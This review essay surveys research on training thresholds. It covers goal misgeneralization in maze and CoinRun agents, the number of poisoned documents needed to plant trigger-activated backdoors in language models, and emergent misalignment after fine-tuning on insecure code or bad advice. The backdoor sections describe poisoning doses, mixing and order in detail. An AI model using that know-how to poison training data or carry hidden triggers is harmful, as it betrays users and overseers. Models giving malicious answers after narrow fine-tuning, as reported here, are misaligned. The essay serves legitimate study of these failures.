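Training on more levels can teach an agent to play well without teaching it the intended goal. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so running to the right earns the same reward as looking for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, many more than the deeper network had needed to close the gap. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

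Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. With the coin placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels, goal misgeneralization was already much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and varied the region's size. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

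The coin experiment did not test any share between 0 and 2 per cent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested shares in this range using three maze games of their own. Each game has an intended goal, which earns the reward, and a proxy goal, which usually leads to the same behaviour. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy can lose reward on it. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Standard training, which draws levels at random from the mixture, needed the following shares.

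| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failing to learn.

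The group's explanation is that rare levels hardly affect the average reward. If the reward on each level is at most 1 and a share f of levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most f on average. With f = 0.1 per cent, its average reward is within 0.001 of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training guarantees only that a policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible, and f is no larger than ε, the policy may pursue the proxy. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, and it can't be used to predict the threshold because ε is unknown for a real training run.

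Their evidence for a threshold, a fall in average score on a logarithmic axis, only weakly supports an abrupt change. They also mapped where individual agents could find the cheese in one maze. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, agents succeeded at more positions but still failed at some. Each map shows one agent, but the pattern suggests that an agent can be partway between the two goals, so the change is more likely steep than abrupt.

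### What moves the required share

Longer training should lower the share required if it brings an agent closer to the best average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on the game with the dish. At 0.1 per cent, agents given standard training gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, the usual length of a run. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match most of the group's other training methods.

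A theory in Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, gives a rough idea of how much longer training would need to be. They extend the Bayesian account that Carroll applied to in-context regression. Apart from smaller terms, their idealized learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

n × G + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes, G is the policy's *regret* (how far its average reward falls short of the best possible) and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a policy that pursues the proxy loses C on each distinguishing level, so G = fC, and the intended policy has no regret but is more complex by Δλ. The learner then switches to the intended policy when

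n / log n = Δλ / (fC)

If distinguishing levels were ten times rarer, training would therefore need slightly more than ten times as many episodes. The runs with the dish are consistent with this but barely test the formula, since 1,500 million steps is only 7.5 times the usual length.

Elliott and colleagues also observed such switches during training. They put the cheese in the top left corner of a small maze in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change while estimated complexity rose. These are time-wise transitions. An experimenter who stopped training during the second stage would have seen the agent head for the corner even though the cheese was elsewhere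 in most episodes.

Choosing which levels the agent trains on can lower the required share much further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods in which an adversary, a program that selects levels, stores the levels where it estimates the agent's regret is highest. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary stores such levels and the agent trains on them more often. In the game with the corner, all of these methods prevented misgeneralization at a share of 1 per cent, and some did at lower shares. The most capable version also trained on edited copies of stored levels and used the exact best score for each level. It was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

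Estimating regret is the weak point. When the same method estimated the best score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests, where an agent rarely scores well on a distinguishing level by chance. When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if it could create them by editing levels. For these methods, the share of distinguishing levels the agent trains on is a more informative variable than the share in the original mixture.

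The required share also depends on how visible the proxy is. In the game with the dish, the agent saw the maze as a stack of grids, six marking the dish and one marking the cheese. When the group used one grid for each, every method was somewhat robust even at small shares. Adding grids for the dish made standard training much more likely to fail, even though the levels stayed the same.

Earlier training can also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, and often trained them again on a second object. They then let the agents choose between pairs of objects in 276 combinations. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and swapping the order of two goals with a shared feature could change the final preferences considerably. Shape usually influenced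 the choice more than colour. Langosco's agents had the opposite tendency in a similar test, choosing an object of the familiar colour over one of the familiar shape 89 per cent of the time. A threshold measured for one pair of features or one order of training may therefore not hold for another.

### From new levels to new environments

CoinRun's levels all have the same rules. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, or building worlds with different rules. A number of environments means little unless we know which of these it counts.

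Training on environments with different rules matters most for in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent adapts to a new environment from its recent experience there. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this adaptation improves with larger models, longer pretraining and more diverse experience. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) isolates the effect of diversity better than most work of this kind because it trains each of five models on the same amount of data, 128,000 sequences of 200 steps. These are world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions. The models trained on one or four environments showed no in-context learning and worked only on tasks they had already seen.

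As the number of training environments increased, the models went from recognizing the closest training environment to learning the new one from context. This resembles the switch from memorizing to generalizing in the regression sweep. The paper also reports that overtraining harms generalization when there are too few environments, so testing an early checkpoint could make it look as if fewer environments are enough. But the five models differed in the range of environments as well as their number, so comparing them cannot establish a threshold for the number alone.

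Research on language-model agents has mostly tested whether more environments help. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent, and the score on one web-search test rose from 7 to 47 per cent. The paper reports marked jumps from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500, then smaller gains. The jumps could just as well be parts of a smooth curve, because the number of environments increased tenfold and then fivefold with no measurements in between.

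*EnvFactory* (2026) reports steady improvement as the number of environments increases from 50 to 75 to 85, for models of three sizes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It infers diminishing returns because the first increase helped more than the second. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first would also have helped more if improvement were linear.

In *RLVE* (2025), four language models improved on 50 held-out environments as the collection of training environments grew. The paper argues that more data would not have the same effect, since one environment can generate an unlimited number of problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tests this more directly by fixing the number of problems at 20,000. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on problems from four environments did better on mathematics, outside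 its training domain, than one trained on problems from a single environment. This supports spreading a fixed number of problems over several environments, but the experiment compared only two settings, so it can't show at what number of environments the benefit begins.

Finding the number of training environments at which a transition occurs would require testing models in environments they weren't trained on. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on individual environments gained reward faster than one trained on composites of several environments, but it generalized less well. New levels of a familiar game are also a weak test, according to *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), because success on them quickly reaches its ceiling and could come from memorization. That paper instead tests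 models on a maze and on the code-breaking game Mastermind, both absent from training.

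## Choosing between counts and fractions for backdoors and fine-tuned behaviours

In the maze games, agents learned the intended goal once about 1 or 10 per cent of their training levels distinguished it from the proxy. With ten times as many levels, the same percentage would mean ten times as many distinguishing levels, and the experiments don't show whether agents would need the extra ones. Any threshold for a small, special part of a training set has this ambiguity if it is measured at only one dataset size, because each percentage then corresponds to a single number of examples.

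Researchers have compared counts and fractions most thoroughly for backdoors. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants through the training data and that appears only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, is present. Planting one is a form of *data poisoning*. Larger training sets make this harder if it requires a fixed share of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of documents.

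### Opposite predictions for a larger corpus

Suppose 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, are just enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 6 billion tokens. Their share of a 260-billion-token corpus would be about 43 times smaller.

| | 6 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share that 250 documents make up | 0.007% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the count matters | 250 | 250 |
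| Documents needed if the share matters | 250 | About 10,800 |

The truth could also lie between these two rules. If D is the size of the dataset and k is the number of special examples needed, a simple way to describe the possibilities is

k = C × D^b

where C is a constant. A pure count threshold has b = 0 and a pure share threshold has b = 1. With b = 0.5, a corpus 43 times larger would need about 6.6 times as many special documents. Estimating b requires a grid of training runs that varies k and D separately.

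### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran such a grid for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

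The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The group counted it as successful if perplexity, a score that is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every configuration. With 100, the backdoor failed in every configuration. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

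The threshold was therefore between 100 and 250 documents at every corpus size. It could have risen by a factor of at most 2.5 while the corpus grew 43-fold, which puts b below about 0.24. This rules out a threshold at a fixed share of the corpus over that range, but it doesn't show that the number of documents needed was constant.

Most of that range comes from enlarging the model and the corpus together. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution by clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual data avoid this problem by varying the corpus fourfold at a fixed model size. If the backdoor required a fixed share of the corpus, the number of documents needed would have risen from more than 100 to more than 400, and 250 would have failed on the larger corpus. But these runs show only that b is below about 0.66, so the evidence for a nearly constant count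 is weaker at a fixed model size.

### Mixing, order and learning rate

To test whether the spread of poisoned examples through training mattered, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned sequences from 0.1 to 5 per cent by changing the number in each poisoned batch and how often those batches occurred. Even with very different shares, the backdoor had similar success rates once the models had trained on the same number of poisoned sequences.

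More poisoned sequences were needed in total when each batch contained more of them. The group suggests that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include the behaviour. With batches of 1,024 sequences, 1,000 poisoned ones fill about ten batches if they make up 10 per cent of each, but only two if they make up 50 per cent. In a large corpus with few poisoned documents, hardly any share a batch, so the number of updates that include the behaviour nearly equals the number of poisoned documents.

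The amount of earlier clean training made no difference in this model. The group started from checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each at the same learning rate on entirely poisoned batches. All three models learned the behaviour within four batches. Clean training afterwards slowly reduced the success rate over at least 1,700 further steps, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

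Souly and colleagues also tested *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage in which a pretrained model trains on examples of how to respond. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using 1,000 to 100,000 ordinary examples. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little across this hundredfold range of ordinary data. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the language-switching behaviour, success passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

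The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of data. Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold on GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number needed from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5, while the hundredfold increase in data changed that number by a factor of at most 1.8. A count measured with one training recipe may therefore not apply to another, even on the same data.

Order also mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When the poisoned examples came first, later clean training eventually removed the backdoor. When they came last, the model needed more of them after 10,000 ordinary examples than after 1,000. The group has no good explanation for this, but it shows that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only under some conditions, such as random mixing.

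For GPT-3.5-turbo, the group fitted the success rate with

success = (2/N)^(0.9^k)

where N is the number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the k needed for 80 per cent success by about 17 per cent. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas fit about as well, so this one can't be used to predict the number at much larger N. Their fit for continued pretraining contained no dependence on dataset size.

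### Why a count could govern

Most clean text neither teaches nor contradicts the hidden response to the trigger, so the only updates that strongly affect that response come from the poisoned examples. Each epoch contains k of these, however large the rest of the corpus is. If unrelated updates hardly disturb what the model has learned about the trigger, the count k determines the outcome.

This stops being true if clean training slowly erases the behaviour. In a made-up model, each special example adds 1 to the strength of the behaviour, and each clean example removes a small fraction ε of whatever strength has built up. With the special examples spread evenly, the final strength is

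(k/D) × (1 − e^(−εD)) / ε

The strength is about k when εD is much smaller than 1, so the count matters, and about (k/D)/ε when εD is much larger than 1, so the share matters. For example, if ε is one in a million and the behaviour appears at a strength of 100, it takes about 100 examples when D is much smaller than a million, and about one example in 10,000 when D is much larger.

| Clean examples (D) | Special examples needed (k) | Special examples per 100,000 clean ones |
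|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 105 | 105 |
| 1 million | 158 | 16 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 |

An experiment that stopped at 1 million examples would find a nearly constant count, although the rule for larger datasets is a share of 0.01 per cent. Real models may forget more slowly than this. In one of the Pythia experiments, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of further clean training, so any crossover would probably be more gradual. Even so, a rule found in a sweep may not hold outside the range tested.

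The fraction should also matter when other examples respond differently to the same kind of input. If 100 examples answer a type of question badly and 900 indistinguishable ones answer it well, the lowest training loss comes from answering badly 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying both numbers by ten doesn't change this. A trigger removes the conflict by marking the inputs on which the behaviour should appear. The relevant fraction is therefore measured among the examples that compete with those teaching the behaviour, rather than the whole corpus.

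Souly's experiments with harmful requests paired each request containing the trigger with one that lacked it and was followed by a refusal. The ratio between the two stayed fixed while the amount of unrelated data varied. In the language-switching experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, the other examples were similar questions without the trigger, answered in English. At most 90 poisoned examples were enough even in a dataset of 100,000, where these English answers outnumbered them by more than 1,000 to 1. This fits the idea that a trigger removes the conflict between poisoned and clean examples.

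### Earlier and later evidence

Many earlier studies reported the share of poisoned data because they worked at a fixed dataset size. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the share from 0.5 to 10 per cent and kept everything else the same. The success rate rose from 0 to 0.6 on a hate-speech dataset, while on film reviews it was already close to 1 at 1 or 2 per cent. Share and count rise together when the dataset size is fixed, so these results can't show which of the two determines success. Souly and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier pretraining study, which fixed the poisoned share at 0.1 per cent and trained models of all sizes on the same number of tokens.

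*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) varied the dataset size for models that match images to text. 300 poisoned examples worked equally well with 50,000 training examples and with 3 million, even though they made up a 60 times smaller share of the larger dataset. With 75 poisoned examples, the success rate stayed high up to 1 million training examples but fell at 2 and 3 million. Dilution can therefore matter when the count is close to the minimum needed and have no noticeable effect when the count is well above it. An experiment that tests only counts well above the minimum could conclude too readily that the required count is the same for all dataset sizes.

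Later work supports using a count for fine-tuning, but the number depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the behaviour, and near the boundary the outcome varied with the random seed. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples determined whether the behaviour appeared only with its trigger.

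Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour that also had to survive several later stages of training. They used the same corpus of 100 billion tokens for every dose. When 0.1 per cent of the corpus was poisoned, a model with 4 billion parameters showed the behaviour in at least one of 32 attempts on 20.0 per cent of prompts. This rate was 0.8 per cent at a poisoned share of 0.01 per cent, and 1.4 per cent at a share of 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents. The two smaller doses had one seed each, and the researchers attribute the slight rise between them to noise. The seed also matters at the largest dose, where the average over three seeds was 10.5 per cent.

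This behaviour barely appeared at 2,500 documents, ten times Souly's 250. Harder behaviours probably need more documents, though the later training could also have removed much of this one. The corpus size never changed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of count from that of share. It does separate model size from corpus size, and at a share of 0.1 per cent, success rose with the number of parameters. This supports the suspicion that larger models in Souly's grid needed fewer examples, which could have hidden some of the effect of dilution.

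Souly and colleagues list similar limits. They studied a narrow set of behaviours, did not establish whether more complex ones need more data, and did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training. In a simplified test, fine-tuning on examples of the correct response nearly eliminated the Pythia backdoor. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

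### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on tasks very different from its training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. The effect did not appear on the same questions when they used either of two control datasets, one with secure code and one in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose.

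No trigger separates the bad examples from the good ones here, so by the reasoning about competition, the share of bad examples should matter. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, always 6,000 in total. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75 per cent (4,500 examples).

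Because the total was fixed, these results fit a count threshold just as well. To tell whether the count or the share matters, an experimenter could keep the 1,500 wrong health answers and raise the number of correct ones from 4,500 to 45,000, which would cut the share of wrong answers from 25 to about 3 per cent. If the model were still misaligned, the count would matter; otherwise, the share would. The extra answers also add training steps, so the smaller run should contain other neutral data in their place. To test whether the number of distinct bad examples matters, an experimenter can instead repeat a smaller set for more epochs, which keeps the number of steps the same.

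The kind of good data matters as well as the amount. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training data, models trained on the 90 per cent mixture gave misaligned answers 25.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 43.3 per cent for GPT-4.1.

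The conversations may have competed with the bad examples on conversational prompts without affecting coding prompts. Wang's secure code competed on coding prompts, which may be why misalignment still appeared on general questions at 75 per cent. The two groups used different graders, so the comparison is only suggestive. In another experiment, on bad financial, medical and sports advice, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing in unrelated chat data reduced misalignment only slightly and that the subject of the advice mattered far more.

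Training sets with the same number and share of bad examples can also give different results, depending on which examples they contain. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5 per cent of the bad examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while a different 5 per cent led to 20 per cent. A sweep over the number of bad examples should therefore draw several random subsets at each size, since the apparent threshold could depend on which subset was drawn.

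The order of training examples can matter more than their count or fraction. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure examples and fine-tuned it further on secure code. About 120 secure examples, or 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data, nearly eliminated the misalignment. Part of that recovery may depend on the test. After 10,000 further benign examples, Dubiński's GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent of questions under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery at first, but attributes most of it to differences in response length.

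### How abrupt the onset is

Backdoors appear fairly abruptly as the number of poisoned examples grows. Under the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent takes about four times as many poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about three times as many in one of 100,000. In the pretraining grid, backdoors went from failing to succeeding when the number of poisoned examples rose by a factor of at most 2.5. Both changes are much steeper than the rise in the CoinRun agents' scores. The fitted curve is smooth, though, and seeds disagreed in Pallakonda's runs, so an average could hide a split between runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

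For emergent misalignment, the evidence for an abrupt onset is weaker and depends on the test. On the standard questions, Dubiński's models hardly changed when up to 90 per cent of their training data was insecure code. Training on insecure code alone makes the same models broadly misaligned, so most of the rise occurs in the last tenth of the range. Under the coding prompt, the average misalignment rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 22.3 per cent at a 20 per cent share to 25.0 per cent at a 90 per cent share, so most of its increase came at low shares.

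The average also hid differences between questions. On some, misalignment appeared abruptly past a certain share, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, the group trained six models at three of the shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

The model's internal activations seem to change earlier and more gradually than its misalignment score. Wang and colleagues tracked a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call the "toxic persona" feature, because it responds to text by morally questionable characters. It became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score counts an answer only if it passes a strict threshold, so it could stay at zero while the model was already changing. An experimenter who finds a sudden onset in such a score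 can plot the internal measure against the same shares of bad data to see whether it jumps too.

Some researchers had also reported an abrupt change in a model's internal representations during fine-tuning that predicted when misalignment would begin. This would be a transition over training time, but *An Emergent Mirage* could not reproduce it consistently. The paper found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so a sweep over the share of bad examples needs good and bad responses of similar length and style. Otherwise, the model may be responding to format, which changes along with the share.

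## Judging whether larger pretraining corpora could bring sudden capabilities

Souly's models learned their backdoor once the corpus held between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. If ordinary abilities also need a minimum number of examples, a developer who enlarges a pretraining corpus could unintentionally include enough examples for the model to learn some of them. Text covers many rare subjects, so at any corpus size some could be close to the minimum.

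Suppose two models have the same size, batch size and number of training steps, but one learns from N tokens of text and the other from 10N tokens of the same kind of text. The question is whether the second model has an ability that the first lacks, and whether that ability would have appeared within a narrow range between N and 10N, such as a single doubling. For a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), researchers have to infer the answer from small models, counts of facts in open corpora, and experiments that remove a topic from the training text.

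### How often a fact must appear

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues found what look like thresholds in ordinary pretraining. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as France and Paris in the relation "capital city". For each fact, they counted how many training sequences contained both names. Most of their counts came from OLMo, a family of open models whose training batches anyone can reconstruct.

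They then tested whether, for each relation, a single linear map could turn the model's internal representation of any subject into that of the matching object. To score a map, they used it to edit a subject's representation and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. For example, editing the representation of Miles Davis should make the model answer that he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90 per cent of such edits worked.

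In OLMo-7B, relations consistently passed this mark when their subjects and objects appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made little difference when in training the model reached the threshold. Merullo and colleagues examined eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and relations with enough examples already had a good linear map at the earliest checkpoint.

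Comparing relations within one checkpoint gives useful evidence because they share the same model size, number of steps and total amount of text, so none of these can explain why one relation has a linear map and another does not. But relations differ in more than frequency, since facts about countries and stars appear in different kinds of text. The 90 per cent mark is also a chosen cutoff, and the strong correlation between frequency and score (0.82) would fit a gradual rise as well as a jump.

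A model can know facts that a linear map captures poorly. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84 per cent of the time, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its pretraining data. But only 44 per cent of the edits made using a linear map of that relation worked.

Other evidence shows a looser link between how often a fact or concept appears in training data and whether a model learns it. In *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, a model with 1 billion parameters recalled frequent facts better overall. But between checkpoints it forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

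*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares the order in which models learn to apply concepts, given only their names, with how common the words in those names are in OLMo's corpus. Models learned "active voice" late, although both words are very common. They learned some narrower procedures, such as splitting a long proof into lemmas, much earlier than the frequency of the words in their names would predict. Part of the mismatch comes from the frequency measure, because "active" and "voice" mostly appear in text unrelated to grammar.

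Frequency can also let a model answer correctly without knowing the relevant facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories are mentioned in the corpus of OLMo-2-13B. Countries with more mentions tend to have larger areas, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the one it has seen more often. In a sweep over corpus size, accuracy could rise when the model learns this shortcut, well before it learns any areas.

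### A thousand thresholds and one smooth curve

Varma and colleagues suggested that a language model's average performance could improve smoothly even if each ability has its own sharp threshold. As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 skills, and a model gains each one completely once its corpus reaches a certain size. The thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from 10 billion to 100 trillion tokens, a range of about 13.3 doublings. Each doubling of the corpus then adds 1,000/13.3 ≈ 75 skills, so the score on a test with one question per skill rises by 7.5 percentage points. On a logarithmic axis the score is a straight line, although the model gains each skill all at once.

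Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed this idea into a theory of why the loss of language models falls so predictably with scale. They suppose that models learn separate skills, which they call *quanta*, in order of how often each one helps to predict the training text. The skill of rank k helps on a share of examples proportional to

1/k^α

with α above 1. If a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, a training set of N examples is enough for every skill whose share is at least τ/N. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to (N/τ)^(1/α), and the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to

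(N/τ)^(−(α−1)/α)

This is a smooth power law, although every skill in the theory is either learned or not. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 1.08 from how loss fell with model size in the Pythia family. With that value, doubling the data would add about 90 per cent more skills but remove only about 5 per cent of the reducible loss, because the new skills are rare. Loss is therefore a poor guide to how many abilities a larger corpus adds.

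Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether the number of ones among a different set of three bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with α = 1.4. They trained networks on between 10,000 and 5 million examples and kept the checkpoint with the lowest test loss. On each subtask, networks failed below a rough threshold number of examples and succeeded above it. The average loss fell along a smooth power law as the networks learned rarer and rarer subtasks.

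Under the many-thresholds argument, sudden abilities should appear at every corpus size, but an average over many abilities would hide them. A broad benchmark would improve steadily even though a narrow ability could appear within one doubling of the corpus.

The average stays smooth only if the thresholds are spread out. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 skills depend on one shared component, which the model acquires during a single doubling. That doubling would add about 260 skills, and each other doubling about 60. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats skills as independent, and that arranging them by their dependencies might make more sense. In-context learning is a plausible shared component, because many tasks use it and, in small transformers, it sometimes appears sharply once the number of training tasks passes a threshold. More text could also remove in-context learning,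 since Cagnetta and Christensen predict that it gives way to stored knowledge as a corpus grows, unless the model's size or training budget prevents the change.

Scores on tasks that need several skills would still rise smoothly, but more steeply than the number of skills, as with the ten-digit answers.

### Whether language models learn in jumps

Michaud and colleagues looked for jumps in real language models by measuring the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens of text. The loss dropped at a single model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest this is because several skills help to predict the same token.

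The idea that a gradual scaling curve is made up of many small jumps is hard to test, because a process with no jumps could produce the same curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also note that the sharp drops in loss could be noise, since they had only one training run at each model size. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same corpus, so the experiment varied the number of parameters and not the amount of text.

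They also tried to find the skills directly by grouping tokens that would change the smallest Pythia model's weights in similar ways. Group size fell with rank roughly as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.24 compared with the predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The Domino model, which also assumes discrete skills, fits published results on training steps better, though neither model describes scaling fully. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work from the same year by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs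 that the average had hidden. This is evidence of sharp changes during training, but not necessarily of sharp changes between models trained on different amounts of text.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact. The researchers trained models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and plotted how well the models recalled facts against the number of times the facts had appeared in training. This avoids imposing a threshold on a gradual curve, but a plot that averages over many facts can hide jumps in the recall of individual ones.

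The evidence therefore fits a mixture in which some narrow skills appear abruptly while most performance on ordinary text improves gradually. Whether learning is smooth or made up of many small jumps has little effect on forecasts of average performance but a large effect on forecasts of a single ability, for which the data from language models are weakest.

### Why new frontier models cannot settle it

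A new frontier model usually differs from its predecessor in its corpus, parameter count, training compute and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. If it has a new ability, any of these could be the cause.

Merullo's thresholds can illustrate the problem. OLMo-1B needs about 4,000 co-occurrences to represent a relation linearly, and OLMo-7B needs about 1,000. Suppose a developer trains a model the size of OLMo-1B, then one the size of OLMo-7B on ten times as much text. The table shows three made-up relations that the small model lacks, assuming their co-occurrences grow in proportion to the corpus.

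| Co-occurrences in the original corpus | Small model, ten times the text | Large model, original text | Large model, ten times the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Absent (2,000) | Absent (200) | Present (2,000) |
| 500 | Present (5,000) | Absent (500) | Present (5,000) |
| 1,500 | Present (15,000) | Present (1,500) | Present (15,000) |

A comparison of only the original small model and the final large one would show all three relations appearing. The relation with 200 co-occurrences needed both a larger model and more text, the one with 500 needed more text, and the one with 1,500 needed only one of the two changes. Only the two middle columns distinguish these cases, and developers have little commercial reason to train the models in those columns.

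Reinforcement learning after pretraining can bring out an ability that the pretrained model already had but didn't show in response to ordinary prompts. An ability that seems new in one model may therefore have crossed its threshold in an earlier one.

Training on more tokens doesn't always mean training on more text, because a developer who runs short of new text can repeat the old. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends Michaud's theory to this case by assuming that repeated passes over a corpus do not create new rare skills. Under this assumption, the number of skills a model can learn depends on both its number of parameters and the amount of unique text. If that is right, researchers who vary corpus size should measure it in unique tokens, and a tenfold increase in tokens processed may bring a model no closer to the threshold for a rare skill.

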